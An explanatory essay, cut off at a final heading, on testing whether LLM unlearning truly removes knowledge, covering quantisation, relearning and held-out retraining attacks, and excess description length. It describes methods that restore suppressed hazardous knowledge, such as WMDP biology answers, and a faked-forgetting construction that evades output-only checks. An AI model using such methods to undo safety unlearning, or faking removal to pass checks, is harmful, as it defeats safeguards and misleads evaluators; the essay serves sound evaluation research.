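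Failing this test is weak evidence that the knowledge can be recovered, though. The adversary already has the forget set and the original model, and only needs to detect that someone has tampered with the weights. An odd pattern in one layer would be enough, even if it didn't reveal anyone's birth year. A test of recovery has to require the adversary to produce answers it wasn't given.

So let A be a recovery procedure, T the data it may use, and V a group of people who don't appear in T and whose years it has to produce. Write θ for the weights under test and θ₀ for those of a never-taught model. The knowledge is recoverable within a budget B if

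max over A within B of [accuracy of A(θ, T) on V − accuracy of A(θ₀, T) on V]

is clearly above zero. Deeb and Roger judge unlearning methods by a similar formula, and the attack they ran was retraining on T.

The budget limits data, compute and search. The tester might have no data, a million words of general text, or the birth years of 800 other people on the list. Compute is processing time. Search is the number of prompts, settings or procedures the tester tries before keeping the best.

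Search needs a separate limit because choosing among many attempts by checking them against the right answers adds information about those answers. Among all the programs that simply print a list of 1,000 years, one prints the right list, and an unlimited search would find it without using the model. A small search adds little information. For example, keeping the best of 64 settings can add at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the people in V.

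If knowledge counts as present only when it can be recovered within a budget, whether it is present can change while the weights stay the same. For example, cheaper hardware or a broken cipher could make the encrypted list recoverable. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. They still prefer to test for removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists attack.

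Success is stronger evidence than failure. Suppose a procedure gets 80 of 200 held-out years right, where guessing would get about 50. Luck alone would do this about twice in a million attempts. The procedure had no other source for the years, so the weights must have contained them, even if later attempts to recover them fail.

A failed attempt to recover knowledge shows only that one procedure didn't work with a given amount of effort. Deeb and Roger note that their own test could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The best result so far is therefore always a lower limit on what the weights contain.

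### Clauses that stay in the weights

People can inspect the weights of very small networks directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with two layers of weights to judge whether logical formulas are true. A typical formula has 16 variables in four groups of four, called clauses, and is true if every variable in at least one clause is true. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause and push the output towards "true", while others reduce false positives.

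Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and used three methods to remove it. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy further on the clause and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data that leaves the clause out. The researchers tuned each method so that the network stopped recognising the clause but still recognised the others.

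They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and noted when a network again recognised at least 80% of the cases that satisfy the removed clause. The table shows the median number of epochs for the runs that reached 80%. Distance is the cosine distance between the weights for the clause before and after removal, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

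| Removal method | Distance | Epochs, removed clause only | Epochs, all clauses | Epochs, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent removed the behaviour but left the encoding almost unchanged. Anyone who understands these networks could read the clause from the weights without data or training. Fine-tuning on only the other clauses also restored the behaviour in 46% of runs. This figure may overstate recovery, because the 80% criterion ignores false alarms, so a network that had just become more likely to answer "true" would also meet it. But the distilled networks were fine-tuned on the same data and never recovered, which makes this explanation less likely.

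For distillation, a distance of about 1 doesn't prove that the clause is absent. The new network starts from random weights, so its weights would probably point in unrelated directions even if it had learned every clause. Better evidence is that its training data left the clause out and that fine-tuning on other clauses never produced it. The distilled network is close to one that was never taught the clause, so the 17 epochs it needed are a rough estimate of how long the clause takes to learn from scratch. Gradient ascent left enough of the clause in the weights to cut that to 7. When clauses shared variables, 6% of the distilled networks did recover the missing clause after training on other clauses, perhaps because some of what they had learned also applied to it.

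Kodama and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly along the line of the original removal. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reverses the removal rather than disturbing it at random. The symmetry of the task may also explain this result. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so any training tends to shift their weights together, which would put both movements on the same line.

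Nobody can read a large language model's weights this completely, but large models show signs of the same pattern. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes earlier work in which unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly certain neurons in the last layers respond. The knowledge was stored in the vectors those neurons add to the activations, and fine-tuning didn't change those vectors.

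### Recovery by rounding

Many users shrink a model by quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The simplest form rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this alone can bring unlearned knowledge back.

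In the paper's example, the largest weight is 200, so the step between rounded values is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 4, rounding to 4 bits would turn both values into 0 and erase the change, while rounding to 8 bits would give 3.1 and 4.7 and preserve it. Unlearning tends to make small changes because developers want to protect the model's other knowledge. The peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is usually 0.00001 or less in unlearning, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. The changes can therefore be so small that rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits gives nearly the same weights as rounding the original.

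Zhang and colleagues tested this on news articles and the Harry Potter books. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuations of passages from the books match the original wording.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
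| NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Gradient ascent with the penalty scores about the same as the retrained model at full precision, but close to the original model at 4 bits. The retrained model's score hardly changes at 4 bits, so rounding doesn't create the knowledge. (A second table in the paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for the penalty method at full precision, but the same 75.6 at 4 bits.) Across the methods that protect the retain set, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% appears to be relative to the original model at 4 bits.

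Rounding discards much of the detail in every weight, including the small changes that had been suppressing the answers. It therefore increases the usable information about the books, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it can't add any information. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) ranks quantisation among the easiest attacks, since it needs no special prompts, no access to the training process and no optimisation on the forget set.

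Later results are mixed. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six methods on the same two collections. The paper describes 4-bit rounding as undoing unlearning, but its scores show almost no recovery. No score for reproducing or answering questions about the forgotten material rose by more than 1.4 points, and many fell. Gradient ascent with the penalty scored 0.0 on the books both before and after rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw its score jump to 75.6 after rounding. A likely reason is that the later training runs moved the weights further. On the news articles, the versions of gradient ascent that protected the retain set had removed so little that there was little to recover.

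In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) made a model unlearn by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. Simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 0.8% to 15.1% for gradient difference, and from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent. The effect disappeared when they merged the adapter into the model and quantised the result to 4 bits with standard software. Their 8-bit simulation also looks faulty. Finer rounding shouldn't destroy knowledge that survives coarser rounding, but every method scored 0% at 8 bits, including one that had failed to unlearn and scored 64% at full precision and 61% at 4 bits.

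Rounding can mislead in both directions. Lee and colleagues point out that it can lower a score by impairing the model's writing, regardless of what knowledge the weights contain. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, one unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after 4-bit rounding. But the retrained model scored 35.4 at the same precision, so the rise isn't evidence that the unlearned model retained the articles.

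Developers can also design unlearning to survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in selected layers, so that more of the changed weights round to new values. Models unlearned with *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. Such results rule out recovery by rounding, but a large change to the weights doesn't necessarily remove any knowledge. In a network that replaces negative activations with zero, a developer could double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve all those leading out of it. Many of those weights would then round to different values, but the network would compute exactly the same outputs.

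## Relearning tests and what they show

Further training can undo larger changes to the weights than rounding, which can undo only small ones. Much of the evidence that unlearning hides knowledge comes from relearning tests. In these tests, a tester fine-tunes a model after unlearning to see whether, and how fast, the removed knowledge returns. The tests differ mainly in the fine-tuning text, which can be the forget set itself, a few passages from it, harmless text, or some of the removed facts, in which case the tester asks about the others. The choice matters because if the text contains or implies the answers, a model that was never taught them would learn them too, so a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the weights held them before.

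### Counting the steps

Relearning time is the number of training steps a model needs to regain a set accuracy when the tester fine-tunes it on the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues used it on image classifiers in 2019. Psychologists measure human memory in a similar way and call faster relearning "savings". *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests for savings in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrained the models on the first language, checked them every 100 steps and interpolated between checks to estimate when they crossed an accuracy threshold. The models that had switched languages reached the threshold sooner than the comparison models.

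Any working model will eventually learn the answers if they are in the training text, so only the speed of relearning is evidence, and it has to be compared with the speed of a model that was never taught them. Suppose a model needs 50 steps to get back to 80% accuracy on the birth years after unlearning. If a never-taught model needs 500 steps, the weights probably still held much of the list. If it needs 55, the 50 steps mostly show how quickly a model can memorise such a list. Deeb and Roger see the need for this comparison as the main problem with relearning time, because making a never-taught version of a large model would require running its original training again.

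Published relearning tests don't always include a comparison with a model that was never taught the facts. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes each unlearned model on the forget set for one epoch and reports how far a combined score falls, so it compares each model only with itself before the fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also plots a model retrained without the forget set. Its method slows relearning more than gradient ascent does, but doesn't match the retrained model. *Compared to What?* (2026) added facts by fine-tuning, so it could make a never-taught model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without those facts. The unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught model. They also gave the right answers far lower probability than the never-taught model did, which is a second trace of the forget set.

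The number of steps also depends on the training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods delayed the relearning of hazardous biology, but only at small learning rates. With a wide enough range of rates, none of them prevented it. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), changing the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) reversed the result. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, even though the fine-tuning text included the forgotten answers. A model trained only on the retain set didn't learn them either, so the failure doesn't show whether unlearning worked.

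A model can also appear to resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. It rose little for models that had already lost most of their general abilities.

### A few passages from the forget set

A tester can also fine-tune the model on only a small part of the forget set and see whether the rest returns. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) did this to a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter, using sentences from the first three books. With 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the series, the model came close to the original Llama 2.

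Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that such text directly answers some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. The comparison with the original model shows how much there was to recover, but not how much a model never trained on Harry Potter would learn from the same text.

Hu and colleagues therefore required that the fine-tuning text contain no direct answer to any test question. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an unlearned Llama 2 on Harry Potter excerpts, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for house-elves, the model again answered "Hermione Granger". In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten invented authors from TOFU. After they fine-tuned it on questions about one of an author's books, it could again name another book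 by that author. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. More fine-tuning didn't always raise the success rate, which fell after 40 steps on TOFU.

Llama 2's original training data almost certainly included Hermione's name too, so the first experiment shows that the name was in the weights but not which text put it there. The source doesn't matter to a developer who wants to remove the name.

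### Harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, so *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tests recovery by fine-tuning on ordinary web text, which takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. In a comparison of six published unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning on school arithmetic word problems raised the RMU version's score on WMDP biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. Arithmetic problems contain no virology, so re-teaching can't explain the rise.

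The version unlearned by gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its score on a general knowledge test rose more, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged the whole model, and the arithmetic repaired it. Some of the biology answers may therefore be educated guesses by a model that can reason again, so the tester should report general performance alongside recovery.

Unrelated text can bring back some forgotten material. Earlier work had concluded that recovery depends on how close the text is in topic to that material, but it compared collections of different sizes and ran through each one once, so larger collections got more training steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave every collection the same number of steps and counted the best score reached during training, and most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem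 ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

One study found that sentence form affected recovery more than topic did. The researchers made Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors, then asked it for the authors' full names. Fine-tuning on the same kind of question about other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember, brought the forgotten names back, sometimes within a few steps. Fine-tuning on different questions about the forgotten authors was less effective, and in one setting had no effect, even though those questions contained the authors' names. Re-teaching can't explain this pattern, since the text without the answers recovered more than the text with them. It looks as if unlearning had suppressed a way of answering, and practice on similar questions restored it.

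The effect of form also makes negative results harder to interpret. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that relearning needs fewer examples when their format matches that of the text used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may underestimate how much knowledge the weights hold.

Feng and colleagues also show that re-teaching can happen when the fine-tuning text seems unrelated to the test questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. The set also has ten questions about each author, so a random split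 would put questions about the same author in both the fine-tuning and test data. Whatever the cause, the same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out re-teaching. It has five steps.

1. Collect facts so independent that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
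2. Split them at random into a set T, which the attacker will see, and a held-out set V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Score it on V.

If the model answers questions in V after training on T, it can't have learned the answers from T, so they were already in its weights. The test can work because T and V went through the same unlearning. Whatever suppresses the facts in T may also suppress those in V, so training the model to answer questions in T again may remove that suppression for both.

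Deeb and Roger had to work to keep the questions in T and V independent. The WMDP benchmark, for example, contains two nearly identical questions about the purpose of a file in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, training on T would teach the answer to the one in V. They removed near-duplicates and questions built on shared templates, leaving only 785 of 3,260 questions, a set they call WMDP-Deduped. The Years dataset asks when major events of the twentieth century happened, with options only a few years apart. They split MMLU, a general exam, by putting whole groups of subjects in either T or V. The fourth dataset is Random Birthdays.

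They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for retraining and scoring, because unlearning should remove a fact whatever its format. They tried six learning rates for up to six epochs, kept the best accuracy on V, and averaged over two choices of V. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers to the same questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

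To summarise the outcome they use a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

The original model also goes through the retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format raises both numbers. But the ratio normally can't fall to zero, because a model guessing among four options still gets 25% right. The floor is 25% divided by the original model's accuracy. The table shows the floor for three possible accuracies and what a recovery rate of 88% means. The last column uses the accuracy formula from the first section.

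| Original model's accuracy | Recovery rate of a guessing model | Accuracy at a recovery rate of 88% | Share of the original model's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 88% | 64% |
| 80% | 31% | 70% | 68% |
| 60% | 42% | 53% | 64% |

For facts from the original training (Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped), all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88%. Measured in bits, that is around two thirds of the information in the original model's answers. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because retraining still recovered much of the unlearned facts on Years when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%.

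These tests lack a control, because nobody has a Llama 3 that was never taught twentieth-century history. For these three datasets, the argument that retraining did not simply re-teach the facts therefore depends on how the facts were chosen, and Feng and colleagues' result with Phi-1.5 suggests that hidden regularities can survive careful selection. Such regularities are unlikely to account for most of an 88% recovery rate, but they could account for part of it.

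Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the weights, so a relearning test examines a new model instead of the unlearned one. They prefer to change only the prompt, and they recovered many answers by adding an instruction to focus on certain words of the question. Their objection is fair if the issue is what users will get from the model as it stands, but it has less force if the issue is what the original weights contained, because T didn't supply the answers.

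Later work has adopted the design but not always the ratio, and some papers instead report how much accuracy rises after retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains why this can mislead when models start from different accuracies. For example, a model that goes from 25% to 60% gains 35 points, while one that goes from 55% to 65% gains only 10 but ends up giving more right answers. The paper recommends measuring recovered knowledge by held-out accuracy after retraining.

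Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, define "recovery rate" differently, as the share of successfully unlearned items that come back. If the original model answers 80 questions correctly, unlearning suppresses 40 of them and an attack restores 20, their recovery rate is 50%. Deeb and Roger's ratio would be 60/80, or 75%, assuming the attack changed no other answers.

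### The birthdays

The birthdays gave a different result. Llama 3 had no prior knowledge of these invented people, so Deeb and Roger first taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the three unlearning methods. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

This dataset also allows a proper control, the never-taught model from the first section, which reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. Deeb and Roger put their sampling error at up to 5.5 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish such a result from absence of the knowledge. Even an accuracy of 35% would amount to less than 0.04 bits of information per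 person.

An early version of the study reported that retraining recovered the birthdays as well. An ICLR reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared. The results for the other three datasets didn't change.

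Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. *SoK* (2025) adds that recently fine-tuned facts are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during any further training, so an unlearning method may get credit for a loss that other training would also have caused. Another possibility is that the model memorises each random birthday separately, so retraining on some can't restore the others even when the model still stores them. RMU's high recovery rate is evidence against this as a general explanation, since retraining did restore held-out birthdays from the same list. The other two methods could still be suppressing each birthday separately.

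It is therefore unclear whether the 1,000 birth years in the running example would come back. They are random, like Deeb and Roger's birthdays, but they were in the original training text, like the facts that came back. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning methods on knowledge from the original training, because some methods looked more robust than they are when tested on the fine-tuned birthdays.

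### Right letters with wrong reasons

Most of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the scoring method can change the conclusion. One method lists the options as A to D and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. Another omits the letters and compares the average probability of the words in each answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them both ways on WMDP biology. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially for models unlearned with NPO. An optimised string of text placed before the question had a similar effect, bringing accuracy to 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself.

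A model can also choose the right letter but give a wrong explanation. In one analysis of the six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, the analyst took the RMU version and a variant of it and removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted their activations. This raised RMU's accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.0% to 53.9%. The analyst then had both models write out their reasoning on a small sample of questions where their answers had changed from wrong to right. Only 40% of RMU's texts and 47% of the variant's supported the right answer. The others contradicted it, were incoherent or gave no support for it. A smaller check after fine-tuning on arithmetic showed a similar pattern.

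Two facts weaken this result. On questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the texts supported the answer, so much of the incoherence comes from damage to the models' writing. Some right answers must also be luck. If a model can answer 38.5% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it scores 53.9%, and more than a quarter of its right answers are guesses.

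Whether the reasoning looks genuine matters more for judging danger than for judging whether the weights contain the answer. Someone who wants to culture a pathogen needs more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But a model that picks the right birth year for 60% of held-out people has the information, even if everything it writes about those people is nonsense.

### Testing for absence without a reference model

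The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting every recovery score with the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the reference used to identify leftover knowledge, but notes that retraining a model to serve as that reference is often infeasible. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) examined how much a tester can learn without one. They taught small models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, eight made-up facts, four to be forgotten and four to be retained. To check their tests, they also trained a reference for each model by repeating the training without the four facts to be forgotten. Nine models and five random seeds gave 45 cases, which together included 820 unlearned models.

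One of their tests needs no reference model. For each forgotten fact, it takes the unlearned model's loss on wordings that no training used and subtracts the loss of the base model from before any of the facts were taught. It does the same for similar facts that no model ever saw. If the difference is significantly lower for the forgotten facts than for the unseen ones, the unlearned model still has some of the knowledge. In a final check, the test detected the knowledge in the taught model in all 45 cases and detected none in the reference model in 44 of them.

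The test compares ranks, so it needs enough facts to work at all. With m forgotten and n unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is

1 / C(m+n, m),

where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m+n. Four of each give 1/70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and correcting for that requires 1/400, so no model could have failed however much it remembered. With 16 unseen facts the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820.

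Passing doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Among the models that passed, only 28% were equivalent to a never-taught model within the variation between repeated retrainings. Yang and Yeung therefore tried to build a full certificate, which set fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on how far the model ended up from the taught one after relearning the forgotten facts. The never-taught reference met all the conditions in only one of 45 cases. The limits were too strict for these models, since even the taught model, before any unlearning, failed the condition on retained facts in 41 cases.

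They then reset the limits based on how the reference models behave and how much repeated retrainings differ. Under the new certificate, 38 unlearned models passed in 15 cases, and the other 30 cases were inconclusive. Of the 38, 29 came from the model family whose retrainings varied most, which therefore had the loosest limits. With the strictest limit applied to every family, only four models passed. The new certificate still requires reference models, because its limits are based on them.

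Yang and Yeung also faked forgetting by taking the taught model, with all its knowledge intact, and subtracting 10 from the scores of the words in the answers it was supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, every test that only runs the model on inputs failed to detect this. They note that a relearning test would expose it, because the suppressed model relearns instantly.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) guards against fake outputs by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models. The method rejected more than 99% of models whose unlearning was faked. It requires the original model but not a retrained one. However, changed activations are weak evidence that knowledge was removed from the weights, because RMU changes activations by design and fine-tuning still recovers the knowledge.

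Yang and Yeung also prove that, under their assumptions, a tester without a reference model can reliably choose a good unlearned model only if the available measurements determine how well the reference would do on the forgotten facts. The measurements don't determine this on TOFU. A model retrained without the forgotten authors has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about them, compared with about 8 on new questions, because much of the answers can be predicted from the dataset's style. The test that needs no reference therefore rejected every unlearned model. The invented birth years are easier to test because the die fixes the baseline, so the tester doesn't have to train a model to find it.

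### What a failed recovery leaves open

Suppose a tester makes a model unlearn all 1,000 birth years and retrains it on 800 of them, and the model then scores 25% on the other 200. Those years may be gone from the weights, but the learning rate could also have been wrong, or the model could be too damaged to answer. The tester can check the learning rate by trying more settings, and check for damage by measuring the model's general performance.

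The possibility that unlearning suppressed different facts in different ways is harder to rule out, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge this as a weakness of their test. They built a model that hid some birthdays while still answering others, and retraining recovered the hidden ones, but they don't know how far this result applies to more natural cases.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a way to create separate mechanisms on purpose. The method first unlearns a set A while training the model to keep a set B, and then unlearns both. The first stage is meant to create a mechanism that suppresses only A. Later fine-tuning on B switches off whatever suppresses B, but A stays suppressed. A test with B as T and A as V would then fail to recover A, although the weights still contain it. A random split helps because T then includes facts from both sets, but it wouldn't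 help if each of the 1,000 birth years had its own suppressing mechanism.

The test also can't be used to measure skills, because it needs facts that don't imply one another. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practicing one half teaches a good deal about the other half, so the skill can't be divided cleanly into T and V.

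## Counting the bits needed to bring knowledge out

Relearning tests show whether knowledge comes back and how fast. A tester can also measure how much information they have to add to a model to bring the knowledge out. If a few bits make the model answer thousands of questions correctly, those bits can't have contained the answers, so the weights probably did. Bringing out knowledge this way is called eliciting. If the tester has to add about as much information as the model then shows, the procedure has taught the model something new. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that don't imply one another, but this measurement doesn't, so it also works for skills such as arithmetic.

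### Adding up the losses

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from a quantity called prequential code length. The tester shows the model training examples one at a time and notes its loss on each answer before training on it. The prequential code length is the sum of these losses:

Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), with ℓ = −log₂ p.

Here xᵢ is the question, yᵢ the answer, θᵢ₋₁ the weights after the first i − 1 examples, and p the probability those weights give to the right answer.

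The sum is also the length of a message that transmits the answers. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on the training settings. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes each answer using the model's current probabilities, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Bob decodes it, and both train on it before moving to the next. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him its weights.

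Some of those bits don't improve the model, because even after training it can't predict every new answer perfectly. Excess description length (EDL) leaves them out:

EDL = Σᵢ [loss before step i − final test loss].

The final test loss is the trained model's average loss on examples outside the training data. On a graph of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area as a rough estimate of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can take from data.

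Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 100 of the 1,000 invented people and holds out the other 900. If the weights already store the years but the model doesn't output them, its loss might start at 2 bits per person, the same as for random guessing, and drop to 0.1 bits after three people. A loss of 0.1 bits means the model gives the right year a probability of about 93%. The losses add up to 3 × 2 + 97 × 0.1 = 15.7 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 5.7 bits. Yet the loss on the 900 held-out people has fallen by 1.9 bits each, or 1,710 bits in total.

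If the years are absent, the loss on each new person is 2 bits, because the years are independent. The losses add up to 200 bits, the held-out loss stays at 2 bits, and EDL is 0. Memorising all 100 years in later passes through the data wouldn't change this.

A low EDL can therefore mean that the knowledge was almost ready to use or that the model learned nothing it could apply to other people. To tell these apart, the tester also needs to know how much held-out loss fell. Donoway and colleagues' equation makes EDL divided by n a lower bound on the total improvement in the model's predictions from training, although they call EDL an upper bound on that improvement. In the hidden case, EDL divided by n is 0.057 bits per person, while the actual improvement is 1.9.

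EDL can also be negative. If later passes made the model so overconfident that its held-out loss rose to 3.3 bits, the EDL in the absent case would be 200 − 330 = −130 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data.

### Eliciting and teaching

Random birth years can't illustrate teaching, because examples about some people don't help a model predict the next person's birth year. Suppose the developer invents a much larger population with 50 equally common surnames and gives everyone with the same surname the same birth year. A never-taught model can learn this rule only from examples that include the surnames. If it guesses at new surnames and is always right about those it has seen, the three cases compare as follows after 100 examples.

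| Case | Sum of losses | Final held-out loss | EDL | Fall in held-out loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random years, hidden in the weights | 15.7 bits | 0.1 bits | 5.7 bits | 1.9 bits |
| One year per surname, never taught | 87 bits | 0.27 bits | 60 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Random years, never taught | 200 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The model improves by a similar amount in the top two rows, but teaching it the surnames takes about ten times as much information as eliciting the hidden years.

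EDL per example also changes differently in the two cases as the number of examples grows. For the hidden years, it falls from 1.9 bits after three people to 0.06 after 100. For the surnames, it rises from 0.2 bits after 10 people to 0.6 after 90, then falls back to 0.2 after 500, when there is almost nothing left to learn. Donoway and colleagues derive this rise and fall from the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set. They suggest using the pattern to distinguish eliciting from teaching, because EDL per example falls steadily during eliciting but can rise at first during teaching.

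*Bits That Count* (2026) reports such a difference in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. A few bits in a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues summarise an experiment that supports a causal link between what a model already knows and how much information it needs. After researchers taught models multiplication in one notation, the models needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn a related task. Because the researchers had taught the models the earlier knowledge, they didn't have to infer its presence from the result.

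One example might be enough because it only has to pick out one of the ways a model can already respond. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". If it can already respond in eight ways, choosing the right one takes only 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues add that a single yes-or-no label can supply many bits about which rule applies. That is true when the label is a surprise. If only one of 1,024 candidate rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits. But they also claim that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be this large even when the label's own entropy is small. This is wrong because mutual information is an average that can't exceed the entropy of either quantity, and a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy.

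Even a small EDL with a large improvement doesn't prove that the weights contained the answers, because the task may be easy to learn. If everyone on the list had been born in 1962, a model never taught their birth years might learn this from three examples and produce the same figures as the model with hidden years. Running the same fine-tuning on a never-taught model would show whether the task is that easy.

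That control also helps with answer formats. A model that hasn't been trained to reply with one of four years spreads its probability over thousands of words, so its first losses might be 6 bits instead of 2. Learning the format then adds to EDL whether or not the weights contain any birth years. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

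EDL also depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate meant that the model in the hidden case needed 30 people instead of three before its loss dropped, EDL would rise from 5.7 to 57 bits, almost as much as for teaching the surnames. Training in batches can also raise EDL, because the tester records the losses for a whole batch before the model learns from any of it. With batches of 32, EDL would be at least 61 bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence informative, since some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. But it means that no fixed number of bits separates eliciting from teaching, and comparisons between models need identical training settings.

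### Training a handful of parameters

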